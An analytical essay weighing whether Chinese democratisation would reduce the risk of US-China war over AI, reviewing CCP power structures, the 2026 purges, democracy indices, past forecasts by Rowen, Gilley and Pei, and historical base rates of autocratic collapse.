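# Would a democratising China reduce the risk of great-power conflict over artificial intelligence?

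## China's government and the rivalry over military AI

China is the most populous country under one-party rule and the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). The hope that a democratic China would be less likely to go to war with the United States rests on three claims, each of which depends on the one before. The first is that China will become a democracy. The second is that democracy would change what China's leaders want, or what they can credibly promise to other governments. The third is that this change would make a war over AI, or a war fought with AI, less likely.

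Any of these claims can fail. China may never become democratic, or may do so only after one side has won the race for AI. An elected government in Beijing may want much the same things as the present one. Even if its aims soften, an accident or American fear may still lead to war. Modest doubts about each claim also compound. For illustration, if each claim had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all three would hold only one time in eight.

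### The party, the state and the army

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has governed China without interruption since it won a civil war in 1949. China has a president, a cabinet and a legislature, but the party decides who sits in them. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties by the American advocacy group Freedom House, reports that the National People's Congress formally elects the president and confirms the premier, but top party leaders settle both appointments beforehand. The party also vets everyone who enters the Congress, a legislature of just under 3,000 members. Citizens vote directly only at the lowest levels, where independent candidates often meet intimidation, fraud or detention. Eight small non-communist parties exist on condition that they accept the CCP's leadership.

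Power in the Chinese Communist Party is concentrated in a few leaders. A congress meets every five years and chooses a Central Committee of a few hundred people. The Politburo ranks above that committee, and the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, headed by the general secretary, ranks above both and sets policy. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012 and took a third term in 2022, which broke with the two-term practice of the preceding decades. He is also state president and chairman of the party and state military commissions.

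China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the state. Their highest command is the Central Military Commission, and no elected body or independent court can check its chairman's orders to the troops. A newly elected Chinese government would therefore inherit an army that had sworn loyalty to one of the parties competing for power.

### The leadership in late 2026

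The Central Committee met in full session in Beijing from October 26 to 29, 2026. The official *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (People's Daily Online, 2026) lists 162 full members and 117 alternates as present. The 2022 congress had chosen 376 in all, according to *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Loo (2026) reported in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, for Singapore's Straits Times, that the turnout was the lowest in decades.

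Most of the gap reflects Xi's campaign against corruption and disloyalty. Chen Gang, a China scholar in Singapore whom Loo interviewed, estimated that the party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. The plenum confirmed 33 expulsions, including that of Zhang Youxia, once the country's highest-ranking general, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) noted. The purges have hit the army hardest. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and eight other generals. The commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, a leading figure in the military's anti-corruption drive.

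Observers disagree about whether this is strength or weakness. The communique credits Xi's leadership with removing serious dangers from the party, the state and the military. Chen sees the expulsions as proof that the party as a whole stands behind Xi. *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a purge without precedent since Mao and fear among officials at every level. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the centre but remains frustrated by local officials who pretend to comply. These readings are compatible, because a leader can control every important appointment and still hear mostly what his subordinates think he wants to hear.

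The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027, probably in the autumn, when Xi will be 74. Most observers expect him to take a fourth term, and he has named no successor. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in Infobae, cites one explanation from researchers at the Asia Society. They argue that naming an heir would give power to a subordinate whose decisions Xi could not fully predict, while waiting protects his authority for now. The report also mentions the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, 64, as a man to watch, though the China specialist Xulio Ríos sees no conclusive sign that Xi is grooming him.

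This makes a disorderly succession more likely whenever Xi leaves power, though none of it points towards free elections. Such a succession could lead to reform, a harsher ruler or a struggle among generals.

### What counts as a democracy

Three organisations publish the most widely used measures. Freedom House gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. China has 11 for civil liberties and minus 2 for political rights. Its political rights score is negative because it earns one point, for its safeguards against corruption, and loses three for deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a region, which Freedom House finds it doing in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia.

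The second measure is the *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) from EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group. It covers 167 countries and territories and assesses elections, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, countries scoring above 8 out of 10 are full democracies, those from 6 to 8 are flawed democracies, those from 4 to 6 are hybrid regimes and those below 4 are authoritarian.

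*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly report of the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes electoral democracy from liberal democracy. V-Dem draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Electoral democracy requires free, fair and recurring elections, votes for all adults, freedom to form parties, and elected officials who really hold power. Liberal democracy also requires the rule of law, and courts and a legislature that can check the executive. China ranks 171st of 179 countries on the Liberal Democracy Index, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

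| Measure | Scale | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 9 (Not Free) | 81 (Free) |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | below 4 (authoritarian) | 7.65 (flawed democracy) |
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index, from Nord and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0.04 (closed autocracy) | 0.57 (electoral democracy) |

The American figures also matter, because an argument about peace between democracies requires both countries to be democratic. The Freedom House score for the United States is its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years.

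The three measures agree on present-day China, but they might not agree on a half-reformed China. Measures already disagree about India. EIU gives it 6.96 and calls it a flawed democracy, while Nord and colleagues score it 0.26 and call it an electoral autocracy, meaning a state whose multiparty elections fall short of free and fair. Any statistic about how democracies behave therefore depends on which list of democracies the researcher used.

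Three kinds of political change also need separating, since newspapers tend to call all of them "opening up" or "regime change".

- **Liberalisation** loosens controls without putting the government's power at risk in an election. After American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, his vice-president took over, began freeing political prisoners and tolerated more dissent. By the spring, EIU noted, there was still no timetable for an election.
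- **Democratisation** is a move from rule without free competitive elections towards rule with them, whether or not it lasts. Portugal democratised after the revolution of 1974 and stayed democratic. Tunisia democratised after 2011 and has since slid back.
- **Collapse** is the end of a regime, whatever follows. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria in late 2024, EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) saw only a power vacuum. The parliamentary election of October 2025 was indirect, with a heavily restricted electorate.

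China could liberalise for decades under the CCP, as it partly did after Mao, and the CCP could fall without a democracy taking its place. The claims about peace apply only to democratisation, though liberalisation or the fall of the CCP could change the risk of war in other ways.

### What the two armed forces are building

Military AI includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets or drafts plans. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples drawn from public information dating from 2019 to 2024. Twelve of the listed systems are American, and four of those were already in service. These include Project Maven, which supports intelligence work and targeting; the drone-coordinating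 software Hivemind; and the uncrewed surface vessels of the Ghost Fleet programme. Others, such as the Valkyrie, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, were still in development.

The list has three Chinese entries: ChatBIT, a PLA tool for command work; the Jetank, an aircraft that carries a swarm of smaller drones; and the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship. China had demonstrated all three but deployed none. The list shows both countries working on advice to commanders, drones that operate in groups, and ships without crews. Its twelve American entries and three Chinese ones are not a reliable measure of who is ahead, because the researchers collected examples rather than trying to count every system, their information stops in 2024, and the Chinese government publishes far less about its forces than the American government does.

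Military and civilian AI work are also hard to separate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances in AI, which gives governments a reason to restrict research and trade, as the United States already does with exports of advanced chips. The greatest military advantage would come from advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work, including research and war planning. A country that had it well before its rival might gain an edge in every branch of war at once. Nobody knows how large that edge would be, and this uncertainty is dangerous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who cannot judge what AI weapons will do may overestimate them to avoid underinvesting, and that spending by either side then prompts the other to spend too.

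### Three routes from rivalry to war

One route to conflict is preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead. It might target data centres, chip factories or the power stations that feed them, and might begin with sabotage or a cyberattack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 points, each would lose 20 points by going to war, and each has an even chance of winning today. Fighting now is then worth 30 points to either side. Suppose also that one of them will soon have advanced AI, which will cut the other's chance of winning to one in five and make fighting worth nothing to it. A deal that gave the weakening state 40 points and its rival 60 would be better than war for both if it lasted. But once the rival has its AI, it can take back nearly all of those 40 points, because the weakening state would gain nothing by fighting. The weakening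 state can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack now.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a deal exists but nobody can be trusted to keep it. Nuclear weapons make attacking a far worse gamble than a loss of 20 points suggests, so an attacker would have to believe that the other side would limit its retaliation. The attacker could also be the United States, if its leaders feared a Chinese breakthrough and did not believe Beijing's promises about how it would use the new power. Democracy might change what China's leaders can promise, since a parliament, a free press and independent courts might make a promise harder to break. But these institutions might do little to reassure a rival that is about to fall behind for good.

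War could also start without anyone choosing it. In a crisis, with ships and aircraft close together, automated systems may act faster than officers can check them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical armed system patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, or advises its commanders to. They also warn that AI often fails in conditions its makers did not test, a weakness well documented in civilian AI. A weapon tested only in temperate Europe may perform poorly in East Asia, and nobody may notice until it is in use.

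The last claim in the chain is that war becomes less likely. Even if democracy made China's leaders more peaceable, a faulty targeting system would misread a radar signal just as badly under an elected government. The form of government could still matter indirectly, by affecting how honestly officials report faults and how easily leaders can back down afterwards. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that China's civilian officials report the numbers their superiors want because they fear punishment. If PLA officers do the same with test results, Xi may trust weapons that do not work. Democracies have also hidden military failures, so the difference is at most one of degree.

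The remaining route to conflict is a war over Taiwan, an island that has its own elected government but which the CCP claims as part of China and has not ruled out taking by force. The United States sells Taiwan arms without formally promising to defend it. AI might make an invasion or blockade more tempting if leaders in Beijing believed that drone swarms and faster planning would bring victory before American help arrived. It might also make a war harder to stop if weapons keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters. AI could help the defender too, since cheap drones at sea could greatly increase an invading force's losses in the strait. But a war can begin because one side misjudges who would win, and these weapons are hard to assess before anyone has used them on a large scale.

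Taiwan is a test case for the claim that democracy would change what China's leaders want. The CCP's desire to control the island is not obviously a product of one-party rule, and an elected government would have to consider Chinese voters' views on the issue. It would also face a neighbour that is already a democracy. Nord and colleagues rank Taiwan 29th in the world for democracy, 22 places above the United States.

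## Past and present forecasts of Chinese democracy

The first claim in the chain is that China will become a democracy. Scholars have been predicting dates for this since the 1990s, and several of those dates have passed. The forecasters also explained how they reached the dates, so readers can see where the reasoning failed.

### Rowen's income threshold

Henry Rowen, a public policy scholar at Stanford University, recounted in *When will the Chinese people be free?* that he had noticed a link between wealth and freedom in 1996. Leaving out states that lived off oil exports, every country with an income of at least $8,000 a head was at least "Partly Free" in Freedom House's ratings. He measured income at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. China was growing fast enough to come near or pass $8,000 by 2015, so he predicted that Freedom House would rate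 it Partly Free by then. This was a modest target, since Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, had the same rating.

In a short version of his forecast for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Rowen urged Washington to make normal trade terms with China permanent and to put no extra obstacles in the way of its joining the World Trade Organization. He argued that a richer China would become more democratic and that democracies are less dangerous for other democracies to deal with. He called this a bet. In 2008 the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, quoted George W. Bush and Tony Blair expressing similar views and judged such confidence premature.

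In *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, Rowen (2001) recalculated China's likely income and postponed the forecast Partly Free rating to 2020. He admitted that the forecast might seem to be slipping by a year every year, but attributed the change to a correction rather than to events in China. His evidence looked strong, since in 1998 Freedom House rated all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 at least Partly Free, and 28 of them Free. Rowen conceded that no strong theory explained the link between income and freedom, and relied on the pattern itself.

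In 2007 Rowen again made a forecast for 2015 and added a bolder prediction that China would be fully Free by 2025. The essay, reprinted in shortened form as *China is Moving Towards Democracy* (2010), assumes per-person growth of 7% a year until 2015 and 5% after that, and steady gains in schooling. Rowen knew that China was already less free than its income predicted. He explained the gap with a finding by the Harvard economist Robert Barro that politics lags income and education by about two decades.

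Both predictions failed. Freedom House rated China Not Free in 2015 and again in 2025. But the economic forecast came true. The political scientist Minxin Pei put China's 2014 income at $13,216 a head in *The Twilight of Communist Party Rule in China* (The American Interest, 2015). Adjusted for American inflation, that is roughly $8,500 in 1995 prices, so China reached Rowen's threshold about when he predicted. Barro's time lag offers a partial defence, since two decades after that would be the mid-2030s. But a twenty-year lag gives no grounds for expecting freedom in the same year as the income.

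### Gilley, Pei and the signs of decay

Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University, predicted in a 2004 book that a transition to democracy in China would occur around 2020 and no later than 2030. In *The Young and the Restless*, Gilley (2019) stood by the forecast but agreed with researchers who work with large datasets on democracy around the world that the regime was far more likely to survive than to democratise. He defended the forecast on the grounds that a prediction is only interesting before the odds shift, since predicting democracy in Eastern Europe in 1989, for example, would have impressed nobody.

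That is a good reason to look for early signs of change, but it doesn't support the choice of 2020. Gilley mostly found signs of discontent. The quality of government had stagnated while incomes rose. China had 17 million more men than women between the ages of 20 and 40, many of them unmarried and restless in smaller cities that foreign visitors rarely see. Contacts in China told him that provincial officials were reviving an old saying about rotating the guard when the melons ripen, as a hint that Xi should retire in 2022. Xi took a third term instead. The forecast's central date has passed without a transition, and its outer limit is four years away.

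Pei, who teaches at Claremont McKenna College, replied to Rowen in 2007 in *How Will China Democratize?* He thought it premature to name a date and suggested asking how China might become free, not when. But in early 2013, in The Diplomat's *5 Ways China Could Become a Democracy*, he called a transition within 10 to 15 years "a high probability event", which means between 2023 and 2028.

He gave two reasons. The first was age. One-party regimes attract careerists, grow corrupt and lose their sense of purpose, and none had lasted longer than the Soviet Communist Party's 74 years. The ruling parties of Taiwan and Mexico had managed 73 and 71. The CCP was then at 63. The second was income. Authoritarian governments outside the oil states, Pei wrote, seldom survive once income passes $6,000 a head, and China had reached about $9,100. He sketched five ways in which the party might fall:

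- a negotiated exit while it was still strong
- late reforms that ran out of control, as Mikhail Gorbachev's did in the Soviet Union
- a mass uprising that the army refused to crush
- a financial crash
- an environmental disaster.

The argument from age was weak from the start, because it rested on only three regimes and treated the longest any regime had lasted as a limit. The CCP passed 74 years in power in October 2023. North Korea's government, founded in 1948, had done so a year earlier.

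The argument from income had stronger support. In his 2015 essay, Pei counted 87 countries richer than China, of which Freedom House rated only 18 Not Free. He classed 16 of those as oil states, though one was Belarus, which received subsidised energy from Russia. The other two were Thailand and Cuba. The count shows that rich dictatorships without oil were rare in 2015, but because it covers a single moment, it cannot show how quickly a country in China's position tends to change.

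In *China's trapped transition*, Zakaria (2014) reported Pei's view that China had not already democratised because its leaders had stayed united and ruthless, while those of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia had split. A year later, Pei argued that this unity was gone. He said Xi had destroyed the collective leadership and jailed rivals once considered untouchable, and that those who remained were surely waiting for a chance to act.

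By that reasoning, the party should have been close to collapse. Pei (2016), in *Transition in China?*, expected a long period of decay and then a sudden breakdown through "refolution", in which limited reform sets off a revolution. In a New York Times interview, *Minxin Pei on the Future of Communist Rule in China* (2016), he placed this scenario in the mid-2020s and thought the party was unlikely to keep power in its existing form past 2030. By late 2026, the party had not attempted such reform, and Xi had tightened control and was still carrying out purges.

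Pei has since become more pessimistic. *The Broken China Dream* (2025) is about how economic reform revived totalitarian rule, and its publisher describes the dream of a free China as over for the foreseeable future. In the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025), he says the only real opening came in the 1980s, when liberals such as Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang ran the party's daily business. After 1989 the party purged the liberals, which ended any chance of gradual reform from above. Economic growth then made the party popular without further concessions, which removed the pressure to reform.

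Pei's view of corruption changed most strikingly. In 2016 he treated it as the leading symptom of a regime near its end. In 2025 he described how it had helped Xi, because so many senior officials had taken bribes that a determined leader could use anti-corruption investigations to remove anyone he liked. Corruption can evidently weaken a ruling party or strengthen its leader. A forecaster who counts it as a sign of collapse needs a way to tell which is happening, and Pei had none in 2016.

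### The case for a durable party

Andrew Nathan of Columbia University had also expected the CCP to fall after 1989. In *Authoritarian Resilience*, Nathan (2003) attributed its survival to four changes. Leaders now handed over power by agreed rules. Officials rose more through competence and less through faction. Government bodies did their specialised jobs with less interference from the top. Citizens had ways to complain, such as suing a government agency or visiting an official complaints office. These channels helped the party because they dealt with people one at a time and directed their anger at local officials. Nathan concluded that democracy was not inevitable, and that authoritarian rule might work even in a modern economy open to the world.

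Nathan correctly predicted that the party would survive, but one of his main reasons was wrong. He believed that no faction had the power or the will to overturn the succession rules, including an informal rule against giving senior leaders a new term after the age of 70. Xi, now 73, has overturned them. Gilley had argued in a reply, *China’s Changing of the Guard* (2003), that the party's institutions fell far short of what a modernising country needed, and he was closer to being right about the succession. Yet the party outlived the rules, so something else must have mattered more, perhaps repression and the absence of any organised alternative, both of which Nathan had also listed.

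In his next essay, *Authoritarian Impermanence*, Nathan (2009) argued that the main lesson the party drew from its narrow escape in 1989 was never to negotiate with society as an equal. Li Peng, the premier who favoured the crackdown, had argued that talking to the students as equals would negate the party's leadership. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union then convinced the party's leaders that he was right. The party would adapt in almost any way that kept it in power, but it would not tolerate independent political organisations.

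Nathan therefore thought that any change would probably come through a rupture combining widespread discontent, a triggering event and a split among the leaders. He did not expect a repeat of the Soviet collapse, because China had no constituent republics with a right to secede and was not in an arms race it could not afford. The second difference looks less certain now than in 2009, because China's rivalry with the United States has grown so much.

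In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Nathan (2013) reported that many China specialists thought the party's resilience was approaching its limits, though he did not quite share their view. He compared the fall of regimes to bank runs, which may be inevitable but happen at times nobody can predict. The timing is unpredictable because people under an authoritarian government hide what they think. Each person will protest only if enough others do so first, and nobody knows how many are enough.

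Small differences in people's willingness to protest can decide whether a protest spreads. In an invented example, ten people want change. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one person is on the street, the third once two are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first protests. Surveys and police reports are unlikely to detect this difference beforehand, which is why even a well-informed observer can misjudge the timing of a revolution by a year or by thirty. Nathan judged in 2013 that fundamental change still looked unlikely, and so far that has held up better than any of the forecasts that gave a date.

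In *The Longest March*, Chin (2017) took the optimists' approach and re-ran Rowen's forecasting model. It did not predict democracy in China before 2030–35 at the earliest, so Rowen's date for a Free China was at least five years too early by his own method. This partly defends the theory that wealth brings democracy, since China would not yet have reached the point at which the theory predicts it. It does not show that China will democratise, and Chin himself expected the process to take a very long time.

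### Forecasts on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions from anyone, and users stake no money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, the site combines these predictions into a median that gives more weight to recent ones.

The Metaculus question *When will The Economist rank China as a democracy* (2021) refers to the EIU index, on which China would have to rise from authoritarian to at least a flawed democracy. In autumn 2025 the median estimate from 41 forecasters was 2085, meaning that together they saw an even chance of this happening by then. A second listing of the question from the same autumn, on the page for Metaculus' *When will China officially cease to be a socialist state?* (2021), gives a median of 2084, a lower quartile of 2055 and an upper quartile beyond 2100. The group therefore saw one chance in four of a democratic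 China by 2055, and at least one in four that it would not arrive this century. In an earlier copy of the democracy question, a third of the probability fell after 2100.

These dates are easier to grasp as an annual hazard, the chance that China democratises in a given year if it has not already done so. A steady hazard of a little over 1% a year from 2025 would give a median date of about 2085, decades later than most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. It would also give China roughly a one in ten chance of being democratic by 2035, far below what Rowen, Gilley or Pei once expected.

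The forecast on a separate Metaculus question, *Will the Communist Party of China continuously control the Chinese government* until 2100, was 25% in late 2024, with the middle half of forecasters ranging from 9% to about 41%. If the party has a 75% chance of losing control by 2100, and China has about a 67% chance of becoming a democracy by then, as forecast on the democracy question, democracy would have to follow at some point in nearly nine in ten cases where the party loses control. That is very optimistic, since generals or a new strongman might just as well replace the party. The mismatch more probably arose because two small groups answered the two questions without comparing them.

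Metaculus users have a good record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but that is little evidence of their accuracy on these longer-term questions. Only 24 people had answered the question about party control. In October 2024 the forecast on the same question was about 31%, also with 24 forecasters, so a few revised guesses can move it by several points even when little has happened in China. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, but the outcomes of these questions won't be known for decades. The figures are best read as a record of what a few dozen interested people believe. They do suggest that it has become rare to expect a democratic China within ten or fifteen years.

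### Why the dates failed

Rowen and Pei both used a pattern across countries to predict when China would democratise. Rich countries without oil are mostly democratic, but that could be because wealth leads to democracy, because democracies are better at staying rich, or because older historical causes produced both. Rowen discussed the third possibility in 2007 but kept his predicted dates. The comparison also relied on countries such as Spain, Chile, South Korea and Taiwan, where the old rulers controlled society less thoroughly than a communist party does. Pei himself told The New York Times that nobody had ever successfully reformed a communist regime into a democracy.

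He later gave that obstacle more weight. In a lecture described by CADAL, an Argentine research and advocacy group, he argued that the legacy of totalitarian rule makes communist dictatorships unusually hard to democratise. He still saw a role for development. Democracy Digest reports that in the same lecture he projected that by 2035 China will be as rich as Chile and have some 300 million university graduates, enough to bring about democratic change "if it wants to". That condition is a large retreat from the idea that crossing a development threshold would lead to democracy more or less automatically.

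The forecasters also underestimated how closely the CCP was studying the same history. It had watched the Soviet party loosen its control over the press and public debate and then lose power. In 2013, as Gilley noted, the CCP banned discussion of seven subjects, including civil society, judicial independence and the party's own past mistakes. According to a theory of gradual democratisation, change would begin in these areas. Pei did recognise in 2013 that the party had spent twenty years trying to avoid a Soviet-style collapse, but he thought its refusal to reform was making one more likely.

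None of this proves that China will stay as it is. Three hypothetical forecasters in 1996 might have put China's chance of becoming democratic at 5% a year, 1% a year and zero. The probability of thirty years without democracy would be about 21% under the first forecast, 74% under the second and 100% under the third. The record therefore counts against the 5% forecast, since it was more than three times as likely under the 1% forecast, but it barely separates 1% from zero. Those two forecasts have very different implications for the rest of the century. China's own history is too short to distinguish them, so any better estimate has to come from what happened to similar governments elsewhere.

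## How often governments like China's have become democracies

The usual way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in a country is to find its base rate, meaning how often it has happened in comparable cases. Choosing those cases, known as the reference class, is difficult. China is an autocracy, a one-party state, the product of a revolution and a fairly rich country that does not depend on oil, and each description gives a different reference class. Narrowing the class removes countries that look little like China but leaves very few cases.

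### How autocracies end

The broadest useful comparison group for China is the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes, Wright and Frantz list in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. These regimes existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. A new leader from the same group does not end a regime, and a regime can end without democracy following. Iran, for example, had one regime under its last two shahs and another after clerics seized power in 1979, with no democracy in between.

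This dataset counts a regime as ended if the opposition wins a competitive election and takes office, if force removes the ruling group and a different kind of government replaces it, or if the rulers themselves change the rules so much that a different group can govern. It also records what comes next, so it can show how often democracy follows the fall of a dictatorship.

When an autocratic regime fell, democracy followed slightly less than half the time. The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, but by one common measure the median unbroken stretch of autocracy lasted 28, because one dictatorship often followed another. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought the regime down, so fewer than one in four led to democracy.

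The yearly rate of democratisation also depends on how often regimes fall. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) extended the list back to 1900 and analysed 300 breakdowns over 5,723 years of autocratic rule, counting each regime's years separately. On those figures, about 5.2% of autocracies broke down each year. If slightly less than half of breakdowns lead to democracy, an average autocracy has about a 2.5% chance of democratising in a given year.

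China is not an average autocracy. If every autocratic regime had a 5.2% chance of falling each year, only about one in sixty would last 77 years, as the CCP's has.

### Ruling parties

Geddes and her colleagues also sort regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. The officer corps controls them in military regimes, a royal family in monarchies, one man in personalist regimes, and a party organisation that can at times restrain its leader in party regimes. In an average year, about 13% of military regimes fell, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

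Autocracies with a ruling party are among the more durable. In the statistical models of Lachapelle and colleagues, they broke down at a little over a third of the rate of otherwise similar regimes without one. If, for illustration, party regimes accounted for half of all years of autocratic rule, the average rate of 5.2% a year would split into about 2.8% for party regimes and 7.6% for the others.

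Over the whole period since 1945, a ruling party's fall led to another autocracy more often than to democracy. But Geddes and colleagues found that about two in three such falls since 1990 have led to democracy. Applying that share to the 2.8% annual rate of breakdown gives a roughly 1.9% chance of democratisation each year.

The two-in-three figure depends heavily on the collapse of communism. Of the 16 communist countries in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, Afghanistan fell to warlords, five democratised, and the old regime survived in the other five. Counting the new states that emerged, about 61% of the countries where the old regime collapsed became democracies. Many of those regimes fell together, when their Soviet patron stopped protecting them and rich democratic neighbours offered help. China has no such patron and is far from the European Union. If its regime broke down, a two-in-three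 chance of democracy would probably be closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invaders gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three in four of those whose rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Geddes and colleagues warn that this comparison does not control for other differences between the countries. However, force played a part in more than 60% of the breakdowns of party regimes, so peaceful handovers by ruling parties are less common.

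China may also be moving out of this class and towards personalist rule. One sign the researchers use to identify such rule is that the leader has had other officers killed or jailed. Xi's purge of the high command and his removal of limits on his own tenure both suggest such a shift. Only about half of the personalist regimes that have broken down since 1990 have given way to democracy, so if Xi has hollowed out the party as an institution, its fall would be somewhat less likely to lead to free elections.

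### Regimes that came out of revolution

The CCP destroyed the old Chinese state in a civil war and then remade society by force. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, count only twenty autocracies since 1900 with such origins. They include a regime only if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, the old state collapsed or changed fundamentally, and the new rulers attempted a radical social transformation. This definition excludes military coups and the mostly peaceful revolutions of 1989.

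These regimes last far longer than other autocracies. They broke down at about a fifth of the yearly rate of other autocracies, and 71% of them lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* puts their average lifespan at nearly 40 years, compared with about 15 for the others.

Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars that revolutions provoke. Radical policies make powerful enemies at home and abroad, and the new government either is defeated or emerges much stronger. Governments that survive have a united leadership, a large and loyal security apparatus, and a society without rival organisations. This protects them against splits at the top, military coups and mass protest, the three main ways autocracies fall. The CCP survived the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, either of which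 might have brought down an ordinary dictatorship.

Based on the start and end dates that Levitsky and Way list, revolutionary regimes have fallen at a rate of roughly 1.2% a year. This estimate leaves out Finland and Hungary, where revolutionary governments lasted only months. The other 18 regimes had ruled for a total of about 770 years by 2022, and nine had fallen.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman's list of democratisations since 1800, in *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020), helps to show what followed the fall of the nine regimes. Competitive politics soon followed in five cases: Albania, Guinea-Bissau, Mexico, Nicaragua and the Soviet Union. It did not in Afghanistan, Bolivia or Cambodia, and Yugoslavia broke apart in war. Five democratisations in 770 years is a rate of about 0.65% a year. Allowing only for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere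 from 0.2% to 1.5%, because there were so few events.

Of those five countries, only Mexico democratised successfully on its first attempt. Russia and Nicaragua are dictatorships again. Albania appears on Treisman's list again in 1997, and Guinea-Bissau in 2005 and 2014, because their first attempts failed.

Some of this durability may come from having a strong party rather than from revolution itself. Lachapelle and colleagues tested the effect of revolution by removing the longest-lived revolutionary regimes one by one. When they controlled for regime type, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam were all excluded. Without that control, it remained significant after six regimes were excluded. The finding is credible, but it depends heavily on a few countries. China is one of them, so using the finding to predict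 that China's regime will last is partly circular.

The length of each party's rule also complicates the comparison. The CCP has ruled longer than the Soviet party did, but whether it has outlasted Mexico's rulers depends on when their rule is taken to have begun. Pei counts 71 years from the creation of the ruling party in 1929, while Levitsky and Way count 85 from the revolutionaries' victory in 1915, a total the CCP would match in 2034. The Kuomintang, the nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war, governed for 73 years counting from 1927 on the mainland, but only 51 of those years were on Taiwan after its defeat.

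Levitsky and Way expect the strength that regimes gain from revolution to fade. Unity among the leaders goes first, as the founders die and ambition and patronage replace belief. The willingness to kill on a large scale fades next, while surveillance and party control of the army last much longer. The veterans who united China's leadership behind the 1989 crackdown are gone, and nobody knows whether today's officers would fire on a crowd in Beijing. The average of 0.65% may therefore be too low for a revolutionary regime as old as China's.

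### The dispute over income

Rowen and Pei expected wealth to raise China's chances of becoming a democracy. *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020) reviews the decades-long debate over whether wealth has this effect. Scholars agree that rich countries are more often democratic. In 2000 Adam Przeworski, Fernando Limongi and their co-authors argued that this was because rich democracies survive, and that dictatorships did not become more likely to democratise as they grew richer. On that view, China's growth would make a Chinese democracy more likely to last but would not make China more likely to become one.

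Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and their colleagues compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. The effect of income on democracy almost disappeared. They concluded that differences going back some 500 years had made some countries both rich and democratic, without the wealth causing the democracy.

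Both studies relied mainly on data from after 1950. In 2003, Carles Boix and Susan Stokes extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that development did predict democratisation. Boix later suggested that the Cold War was the exception, because the superpowers intervened to keep friendly governments in place.

Treisman (2011), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, reran the competing analyses with newer income estimates. He too found no effect of income on democracy for 1960 to 2000. With data back to 1820 he did find one, but mainly over periods of ten to twenty years, and income was almost no help in predicting what would happen the following year. In his 2020 review, an autocracy with an income of $10,000 a head was 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce at least minimally competitive elections within two decades. For liberal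 democracy, the difference was only 23 points.

The longer historical record is weaker evidence about China than those numbers suggest. Many nineteenth-century autocracies were monarchies or narrow oligarchies that extended the vote gradually, and they had far less control over society than the CCP has. Most ruling-party regimes existed in the period when a simple effect of income on democratisation is hardest to find.

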